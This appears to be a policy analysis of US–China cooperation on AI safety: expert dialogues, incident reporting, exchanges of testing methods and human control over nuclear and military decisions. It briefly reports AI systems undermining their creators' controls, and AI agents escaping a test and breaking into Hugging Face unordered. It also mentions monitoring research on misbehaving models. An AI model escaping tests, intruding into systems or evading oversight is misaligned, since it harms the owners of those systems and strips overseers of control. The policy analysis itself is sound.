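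The Venice meeting matters more for the September 2026 agreement. Its signatories wanted states to set up agreements and institutions for an AI emergency. Under the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, experts and national safety authorities would establish incident reporting and contingency plans, and keep an up-to-date list of proven safety practices. Futurism complained that the signatories said much about the response but rather little about what the risks were or how they would arise. The complaint is fair, because officials cannot plan for an emergency that nobody has described. The two governments left the same gap when they created the incident channel without defining an incident.

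The Shanghai dialogue focused on deception by AI systems. Its signatories, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and two staff members of a Chinese government research academy, stated that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. The London statement is the most specific about who should act, giving the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in full. The London signatories expected criminals and terrorists with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted the leading AI countries to share signs of such attacks and the rules on testing to be legally binding.

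### Company scientists in Geneva, and Kissinger's proposal

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, while the largest Chinese AI companies did not attend. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm, arranged the talks, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. This format is attractive because engineers who build the models can change how they work without waiting for a treaty. However, the participants issued no joint text, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them did.

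In October 2023, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard's Graham Allison urged Biden and Xi, in Foreign Affairs, to discuss AI at their coming summit and then appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts to advise them. Unlike Track 2 dialogues, this group would have advised both presidents at their request. At the summit a month later, Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI but announced no expert group.

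### Does any of this reach governments?

The idea of warning other countries about AI accidents appears in texts from both experts and governments. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting in September 2024. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that campaigns on AI risk. Bessent proposed incident alerts that September.

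These documents establish little more than the order of events. No public record shows an official taking the idea from Venice. IDAIS's published accounts describe meetings with senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai but none with Bessent's department. Officials also had more pressing reasons to act, since Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face could have prompted Bessent to think of an alert without a scientists' statement.

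The London statement has the same problem. Less than a month after the scientists called for joint work against criminals and terrorists, Bessent announced a protocol in Beijing on that subject. Mythos probably led to both the call and the protocol.

Participants' strongest claim of influence concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Brookings reported that the two teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use them. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over that decision in November. Kahl said participants in the dialogue were proud of this, and Forrest, its funder, went further and traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary. The experts published before the presidents agreed, but the Biden administration had already made human control US policy in its 2022 review of nuclear strategy, so the dialogue can at most help explain why China agreed. No published document shows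 whether or how the experts' view reached Xi.

Zhang Ya-Qin has said that many governments, including China's, used IDAIS statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*). His claim is hard to check without knowing which policies he meant.

There is better evidence that people close to the official talks listen to the experts. In October 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), a commentary that drew on conversations with a core participant in the Track 2 talks and with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It put a shared classification of risks first among the possible topics. Yuyuan Tantian doesn't say who suggested this topic, but it closely resembles what the Brookings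 and Tsinghua teams have been working on since they started their glossaries.

### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

Supporters of expert talks often cite the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957. Noema credits the conferences with influencing the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Noema is not a neutral source, since its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting.

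The case that Pugwash contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is still fairly good, because the idea behind the treaty was so counterintuitive. Building a missile shield may make both countries less safe, even though it sounds harmless, because it gives the rival a reason to build more missiles to get through it. The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made this argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964. Soviet leaders were unconvinced. Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the argument in 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson's defence secretary put it to him in person, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later.

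The Soviet government opposed limits on missile defences, then accepted them after its scientists had kept hearing the case for them from foreign colleagues. Pugwash probably made the argument familiar in Moscow before the government had a reason to accept it, but this sequence doesn't prove that the scientists changed the government's mind. American officials were making the same argument directly, missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and the Americans had begun to build a system of their own, which gave Moscow something to bargain away.

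Expert talks on AI have produced no reversal like this. Neither Washington nor Beijing had argued that machines should launch nuclear weapons, or that countries should keep quiet about dangerous accidents. The nearest candidate is the Chinese leadership's view of loss of control, which Xi first mentioned as a risk specific to AI, as far as is known, in a July 2026 speech, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Hinton had discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials a year earlier, but Xi also had advisers at home. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned of the same risk that summer. DigiChina also doubts that Xi means the same thing by loss of control as safety researchers do, since Chinese party theorists seem to use "human control" more broadly, to include keeping human judgement and power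 in an age of AI.

The slow pace is another difficulty. Eight years passed between the Udaipur paper and the treaty, and at that rate the Beijing red lines would become law in 2032.

### Who is in the room

Critics can reasonably object that the organisers invite people who already agree. The philosopher Toby Ord, who signed the Beijing text, told Silicon UK that there had been "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines. At least eight members of the steering committee of Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international report on safety research, had also signed IDAIS statements, and Meserole sat on the committee too. A minister who sees three expert texts in agreement may therefore be reading the views of much the same group.

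This objection applies less to the Brookings–Tsinghua talks than to IDAIS, because participants in the talks disagree in public. In the webinar, Lu Chuanying of the Chinese team said he did not expect current methods to lead to AGI. His colleague Dong Ting thought many Chinese researchers doubted that large language models were the only way to reach it, while Xiao described a fierce debate within China. An American official would learn more from these disagreements than from another joint statement, since a government that does not expect AGI soon has less reason to bargain over it.

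Another worry is that Chinese participants are not really independent. Tsinghua is a state university, and Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, is a former vice foreign minister. In a 2026 essay on AI safety, Xiao asks Washington, but not Beijing, to change its mindset. When someone at the webinar asked how the two militaries approached AI, Schneider noted that the United States had published its policies and the group was still waiting for Chinese ones.

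Organisers can reply that these ties are useful, since an expert whom the leadership trusts can carry a message to it. AI Safety in China similarly says that Chinese experts' published opinions help shape the domestic debate, though they are not official policy. The American side also includes former officials, such as Kahl. But Chinese experts have less freedom to criticise their government, so an American can infer very little from their silence on a subject, and their agreement may only mean that Beijing has no objection.

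The experts have no power to commit anyone. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official on the Brookings team, counts this as a strength because governments can explore an idea through the experts and deny any part in it. He added that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies. But Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, said at an event in October 2026 that "it matters a lot to have the official dialogue" because experts cannot give Beijing's approval (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

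The official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 shows how little of the experts' work may carry over to official talks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times by February of that year, and Brookings had published suggestions for the officials' agenda weeks before the meeting. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China centre, still calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic", because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the experts held five more rounds, while the officials met once. Xiao says that each new set of sanctions makes the experts' talks harder.

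## Which kinds of AI cooperation each side can accept

Before American and Chinese officials exchange anything about AI, each government has to judge whether the safety it gains is worth what its rival learns. This is less of a concern in unofficial meetings, because the experts who attend them have few state secrets to reveal.

The existing controls give them little help. Universities check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and companies report some foreign investments to the government, but few of these rules take account of what is distinctive about AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to fill that gap. They separate coordination, in which countries agree on a goal and pursue it independently, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident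 would be coordination, while running a joint laboratory would be collaboration and would give each side far more access to the other's people and systems.

### When helping a rival pays

A country can gain from making its rival's AI safer if the rival's accidents would hurt both countries. In the racing example from the first section, suppose an American safety method would cut the chance of a disaster by five percentage points if Chinese developers used it, but would also help them catch up, a loss of 1 for the United States. If a disaster would mean a loss of 10 for the United States, sharing the method prevents an average loss of 0.5. That is less than the loss from helping China catch up, so the United States should keep the method to itself. If a disaster would mean a loss of 30, sharing prevents an average loss of 1.5, so it should share. Two officials who agree on every technical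 fact can still disagree about sharing if one expects a worse disaster.

How much a country gives up by sharing also depends on what its rival would have found out anyway. If Chinese developers would have worked out the same method three months later, the United States loses a three-month advantage by sharing it, but the extra safety comes three months sooner.

Bucknall and colleagues examine only the risks of cooperation, which they divide into four kinds. Joint safety work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help the rival more than it helps the leader. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid. And it could let a hostile partner commit sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

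They considered these risks in four areas of work. Verification research develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure means shared computers and software. Evaluations test what a system can do and how safely it does it.

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
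|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest kind of cooperation because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification research is nearly as safe, since the two sides can decide in advance what an inspector may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew unarmed observation flights over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Sharing computers is riskier because a cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model.

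These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the gaps between them are small, with no area scoring worse than moderate on anything. The good score for protocols also depends on the assumption that negotiators will leave out anything sensitive. They probably can, but a protocol that contains only common knowledge may do little to change how either country builds AI.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

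A safe proposal can still fail if the other side does not care about the problem. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared concerns in 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They include regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers read the documents in their original languages and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

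They went through the texts line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of rule each discussed. Two of them then graded the countries' agreement on each subject as "strong" if most or all of the material matched, "moderate" if there was some agreement with important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
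|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; simulated attacks on models |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on inputs such as computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

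The two sides agree most on goals that require little of them and that few governments would oppose, such as making AI reliable and consulting experts. They agree less on dangerous capabilities, which matter most for the AI Dialogue. American documents often discussed the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons. A Chinese standards committee mentioned that danger in a 2024 safety standard but left it out of a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese texts about systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more in the American ones.

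The American half of this comparison is dated because it draws heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from the executive branch. The Chinese documents are also more than two years old and predate Xi's warning about loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the order was rescinded, and add that finding common ground doesn't show where talks would do the most good.

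The two studies are also not fully independent, because Saad Siddiqui helped lead both. He works at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings.

### Exchanging incident reports

Bucknall and colleagues count incident standards as protocols, the group they consider safest. They mean an agreement on what counts as an AI incident and which details governments should share about one. An actual incident report is riskier to share than the standard because it describes a real failure.

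Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company instead. A useful American report would include the facts that AI agents had escaped from a test and that nobody had ordered the intrusion. It would also list the servers the intrusion came from and the systems it had reached. Chinese engineers could then block the agents, and Chinese officials would have less reason to treat the episode as an attack. Almost nothing in the report would help anyone train a better model. It would confirm that American agents can break into such systems, but the Chinese company could see that in its own logs.

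The sensitive part is how the agents got in. If they used an unknown software flaw, describing it would let Chinese engineers repair their systems but would also give Chinese intelligence a way into everyone else's. American officials could wait until a repair existed, but by then the warning would be much less useful. They could also leave the method out of the first report and send it later, which would keep most of the benefit.

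An agreed form for reports adds little to the danger that a dishonest government could call a deliberate attack an accident, because it could already do that by telephone.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that today's public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so the exchange would be most valuable for incidents that never reach the news. Governments would also be most tempted to keep these incidents quiet, and Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak agreement on some subjects, including disclosure of information. The main risk in this proposal may therefore be that governments disclose too little.

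### Exchanging methods for testing models

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects carries more risk, because a good test has to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques for doing so can be useful to developers too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". Evaluators use this instruction to measure what a model can do at its best, but it also made models much better at many tasks and now appears in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Test scores can also help rival developers who want a dangerous capability track their progress towards it.

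Officials can share some parts of a test without the others. They could agree on a protocol that sets which dangers developers should test for and when. They could also share the software that runs the tests. A network of national AI safety institutes has already used British and Singaporean software in a joint trial, and Bucknall and colleagues think such tools probably reveal nothing sensitive. Sharing the test questions is much riskier, since writing a set about making a pathogen takes specialist knowledge. Joint testing is riskier still if it gives a rival's experts access to an unreleased model.

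Cooperation is also most beneficial on the more sensitive subjects. In 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Under that approach, an evaluator checks whether the model will produce forbidden text. American evaluators check whether the model makes it easier to build a weapon than an internet search would. A model can pass the Chinese test and fail the American one, for example by helping a user with many small laboratory problems that each look harmless.

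American officials could explain that difference without sharing any test questions. They would tell their counterparts what to measure and let Chinese specialists write their own tests. This is probably the best version of Bessent's exchange for now, but it is worth doing only if Chinese evaluators have not already made the change. Siddiqui and colleagues thought in 2024 that the two countries' tests were becoming more alike.

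### Joint research on making models more reliable

Joint research on reliability is the hardest of these proposals to justify on security grounds, although reliability has one of the highest levels of agreement in the Siddiqui study. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate it, but they warn that some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind those people prefer, making it both safer and more useful.

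A small gain in reliability can make an AI agent much more capable. Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps in a row, and one mistake ruins the task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes about 37% of its tasks. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90%. A research team that cut the error rate for safety reasons would therefore also make the agent much better at hacking or designing weapons.

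Joint safety research would benefit both countries by reducing accidents, as sharing incident reports would. But unlike with incident reports, officials cannot remove the sensitive part and share the rest, because the knowledge that prevents accidents also improves the product. The country that is ahead would also contribute more than it received. Joint work on either country's best models would put secrets at risk, though the teams could avoid this by using models that anyone can download.

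Scientists are already doing some of this work without their governments. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. These researchers publish their results, so a government programme would mainly add money and access to restricted systems, and that access would cause problems.

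Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in a narrower project, joint research on how well monitoring systems catch a misbehaving model, so this might be acceptable. Better monitoring does not make the model more capable, but it may make a company more willing to sell the model, which is another way safety research can speed up AI. Siddiqui and colleagues make the more modest proposal of talks on technical standards for reliability, limited to the safety of commercial products.

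### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines how nuclear powers transfer such technology. Drawing on his work, Bucknall and colleagues explain that both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation. The early devices were also simple enough for Americans to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

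Chinese officials asked for help with the same kind of technology in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining it would reveal too much about the design of American warheads.

The two decisions suggest that willingness to share a safety device depends on how easily engineers can separate it from the weapon. The Americans could explain an early lock on its own, but by the 1990s they thought that explaining the lock would mean explaining part of the bomb. An agreed form for incident reports resembles the early lock, and reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the later one. The comparison is limited because a lock never made a warhead more powerful, whereas many AI safety methods do improve the model.

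RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes from the locks that specialists who already know each other can be critical to later cooperation. That is a reason to start talking before either side has technology to share. RAND, an American research organisation, nevertheless thinks Washington may do better to avoid technical cooperation for now and discuss risk-management procedures or incident reporting instead.

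In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that American and Chinese nuclear specialists began working together after the political opening of the early 1970s. They did so even though the United States was far ahead in nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. The Chinese were latecomers, he writes, and eager to learn.

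But this cooperation did not survive later rivalry. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, says strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). In July 2026 NTI helped host unofficial talks at the centre to keep experts in contact. If officials can drop cooperation on guarding nuclear material, which threatens neither side's lead, they can drop an exchange on AI testing just as easily.

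### Two conclusions from the American lead

Trump thinks the American lead is a reason to share less. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News. In Bucknall's terms, Trump is worried that cooperation would help the rival catch up. This is a good argument against sharing training methods and a fairly good one against joint reliability research. It is a weak argument against sharing incident reports, from which Chinese developers would learn almost nothing about building a better model. It also doesn't account for the nuclear locks, which the United States shared from a position of strength because a safer Soviet arsenal was in its own interest.

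Bessent draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead, which he credits for the two countries' "wholesome discussions", as Avcioglu reported in *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026). A government that is ahead can risk talking because it has less reason to fear that its rival is using the talks to overtake it. But Bessent's claim does not explain why the leading country should share its methods, since it will usually teach more than it learns.

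Trump and Bessent can both be right if Trump is talking about technology and Bessent about procedures. Their positions conflict over tests, which involve both. Neither man has said which parts of a test Washington would keep secret, so American officials have no public rule to follow when their Chinese counterparts ask questions. Bessent's speech in November went further than anything Trump has said in public. The Straits Times reported that he also expected to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI, and that he saw a growing need for "new areas of risk management" as the technology advanced.

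### What Beijing asks for

Chinese leaders want broader cooperation. Xi called for deeper cooperation on AI in his speech to business leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, according to Caixin. In its 2023 rules on generative AI, quoted by Siddiqui and colleagues, China's internet regulator promised international exchanges on an "equal and mutually beneficial" basis. That wording helps explain why chip controls keep coming up. In Beijing's view, Washington is asking for help with the dangers of AI while withholding the equipment Chinese companies need to build it.

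There is a safety argument here as well as a commercial one. Bucknall and colleagues note that some research on the safety of advanced models takes a great deal of computing power. A Chinese company with too few chips may well use them to train its next model and cut back on testing.

Even so, chips are a poor candidate for cooperation under these criteria. Developers use them for nearly everything, so an American official could not sell them for safety research alone. Siddiqui and colleagues also found little agreement on limits to computing power. Trump may be more flexible on chips than his remarks about AI suggest. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he told Fox News in November that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. That fits his general rule, since he would be selling only chips that the United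 States had already surpassed.

Chinese officials have said much less about what they would refuse to share. They have as much reason as the Americans to hide the weak points of their networks and the failures of their companies. The public record contains no Chinese counterpart to Trump's remarks, so it is hard to tell whether "deeper cooperation" would include reports on Chinese accidents.

Beijing may also doubt that an American promise would last. Guo Shan, a partner at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of safety talks. She said Chinese officials see a fight inside the American government and "don't really know who they can talk to".

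### If the partner cheats

Some people oppose nearly all of this cooperation because they expect China to exploit it. They can point to decades of American joint ventures that significantly boosted China's technology industry. They can also point out that Chinese companies have pushed some standards that suit them well through a United Nations telecommunications body, and that international trade rules require governments to use international standards where they exist. Bucknall and colleagues describe both cases but regard the abuse of standards as the exception.

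Both critics and supporters of cooperation can cite Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Bill Gates set it up in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese AI company. Critics can use this as evidence that American investment trains Chinese competitors. But in 2015 a team at the laboratory invented residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning, and American companies gained from it as much as anyone.

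Supporters of a narrow safety agenda can assume that China will misuse whatever it receives and ask whether the exchange is still worth making, so they do not need to settle whether China is trustworthy. Incident reports that leave out the method of entry meet this standard, because a Chinese agency would find little in them to exploit. A list of dangers that developers should test for also meets it. Actual test questions about pathogens and joint research on the two countries' best models do not.

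Critics have a better case against a series of exchanges than against any single one. Officials who begin by sharing harmless lists may come under pressure to offer more, especially if a president wants something to announce at a summit. American officials could guard against this by deciding in advance which details they will never share. The critics' policy of sharing nothing is also risky, because Chinese companies may go on testing for forbidden text while their models become better at helping people make weapons.

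### Duties before release

In his November article for Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the talks between the two governments should now cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. An incident channel, he says, is useful only after something has gone wrong.

This would be safe to discuss by the standards above, because officials would compare obligations, such as which tests a company must run and what it must report, without exchanging the tests themselves. The two countries would not need identical rules. In Bucknall's terms, this would be coordination, with each government regulating its own companies and telling the other what it requires.

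The Chinese side would have more to describe. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese rules required providers of certain AI services to file their algorithms and security assessments with the internet regulator, and that a national standard set out tests to run before a service opened. Biden's order had required American developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but that requirement ended when Trump rescinded the order. The Chinese rules mainly cover services that can influence public opinion, so American officials would have to ask how much of the testing concerns danger rather than politics.

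Abiri says the obstacle is an idea that has already become policy in Washington. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA. Duties that each country writes and enforces for itself would not obviously count as globalist regulation, and Trump has said he wants moderate safety rules. He would still have to accept some obligation on American companies before Bessent had anything to compare. An agreement would also be hard to verify, because a Chinese official could not easily tell whether an American laboratory had run the required tests.

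## The commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear and military decisions

The leaders of both countries have endorsed one rule on AI in their own armed forces: a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed on it in Lima in November 2024. Two years later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on a much broader rule in Shenzhen, but the evidence for that agreement is far weaker.

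### The Lima statement

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that militaries should develop AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

China published two accounts of the meeting. Its main readout, which appears next to the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), has the sentence on nuclear weapons in almost the same words but omits the one on military AI. The military AI sentence appears in a longer summary by a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Because the nuclear promise is in both governments' main readouts, it is better documented than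 anything said about AI in Shenzhen.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he called the commitment to human control a good place to start. A reporter asked how China had come to accept it after refusing to sign a similar text in Seoul that autumn. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," Sullivan said, and declined to explain further, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He also said he had no assurance that Trump would keep to the commitment.

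In May 2026, eighteen months after the commitment, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that little further cooperation had followed.

### A broader promise from three nuclear powers

The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in July 2022. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

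The word "informing" makes the 2022 wording much stricter than the Lima promise. Suppose an AI system reads satellite and radar data and warns a president that 200 missiles will land in 12 minutes, and the president orders a retaliatory strike without any officer checking the warning. The president has arguably kept the Lima promise, because a human made the decision. He has broken the 2022 commitment, because no human helped produce the information he acted on.

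An accident is also more likely to start with a frightened leader believing a false warning than with a machine launching missiles by itself. False warnings could matter more as China's forces change, because weapons that are ready to launch sooner can leave officers less time to question a warning. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the Pentagon expected China to hold much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030.

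### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement to CNBC on 20 November 2026 in three ways that differ in scope. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would require a person to take part even when software chooses a route for a supply truck. He also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which would let software choose the route alone. Later in the interview, as The Straits Times reported, he said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers only the start of an operation, so machines could presumably choose the targets after the launch.

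Bessent was speaking on live television, so it would be unfair to read his words as a treaty, but there is no written text from the meeting to compare them with, and they are the only account anyone outside the two governments has. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more information and had received no reply when it published Frudd's report. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what they would look like or when the two sides would negotiate them.

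The Chinese account, a Xinhua report carried by Global Times, does not mention military decisions and includes only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. He had used nearly the same words at the White House in September, when he spoke of keeping the development of AI "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Because this was already one of his standard lines, it only weakly supports Bessent's account. Xi may have agreed in private to what Bessent described, or he may have repeated his usual line and been understood to mean more.

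Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on the day of the bilateral talks. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war (Global Times, *Full text*, 2026). None of them refers to AI. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments published nearly identical versions. American and Chinese officials could clearly agree on a common text that day, so the absence of one on military AI suggests that they had not reached agreement on the issue, or that one side did not want it in writing.

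The United States and China could later put the Lima promise in writing in at least two places. The declaration commits both countries and Russia to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which could also bring Russia into the promise. Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

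### What "human control" could require

The Czech news page Volny.centrum.cz asked whether Bessent's announcement would require a commander to confirm every strike or only to approve a whole operation. A weaker requirement could let the machine act on its own as long as a person can stop it.

Automated missile defence shows why the answer matters. Suppose 20 missiles are flying towards an American destroyer at 300 metres a second, just above the water. The ship's radar detects them 30 kilometres away, so they will arrive in 100 seconds. The ship has an automatic mode in which a computer chooses the targets and fires the interceptors.

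If a human must approve each strike, the crew cannot use that mode. An officer would have less than five seconds to judge each missile, because the interceptors need time to reach their targets. She would have to approve everything the computer suggests, or some of the missiles would get through.

A rule that a human must approve the operation would allow the automatic mode, because the captain approved the operation when he switched the mode on, perhaps hours before the attack. He would still be within the rule if the computer later mistook an airliner for a missile while nobody was watching.

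A rule that a human must be able to stop the system requires someone to be watching, with enough time to act. If the computer fires two seconds after choosing a target, an officer with an off switch probably could not prevent the first mistake, though she could prevent a second. The rule would, however, allow a defence that turned itself on without the captain's approval, provided that the officer could turn it off.

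Earlier texts from both governments on autonomous weapons point towards the weaker readings. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed rule on who approves what. It exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships against overwhelming attacks from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable as ones that, among other features, allowed no human intervention during the whole mission and could not be stopped once started. The destroyer's defences, with an officer at the switch, would pass both tests.

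The two governments could therefore probably agree that a person must be able to stop a system. Requiring a person to approve each strike would be much harder to agree on, because it would weaken their defences against each other. Even then, they would have to settle what Bessent meant by a "major" action. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has said which operations count or how anyone would monitor compliance.

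The nuclear commitment mostly avoids this problem. A president decides on nuclear use once, and no commander needs to make that decision 20 times in 100 seconds, so approving the strike is nearly the same as approving the operation.

Human approval also does not guarantee human judgement. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an enemy missile, and the soldiers, who had about a minute to decide, believed it and fired. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

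### The REAIM summits

Other governments have been trying to write such rules since 2023 at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The summits' texts are not legally binding, so a government that declines to endorse one is avoiding only a political commitment.

| Summit | What the text asked governments to do | United States | China |
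|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with military AI; draw up national strategies | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Assess risks, keep humans appropriately involved, build confidence between states, stop AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Keep humans responsible for AI-powered weapons, set clear chains of command, test systems, train personnel, share information on national oversight | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

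The United States and China supported these texts less as the texts became more specific. Support elsewhere also fell, from about 60 countries in each of the first two years to 35 of the 85 that attended in Spain.

China's refusal in Seoul is the hardest of these decisions to explain. News reports at the time said the Seoul text called for human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons, but Xi accepted a sentence on that subject in Lima two months later. He may have preferred a promise made directly with the American president to one drafted by American allies. The Lima sentence was also shorter and came without the rest of the Seoul programme. Beijing has not given a conclusive reason.

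### How far the norm has come

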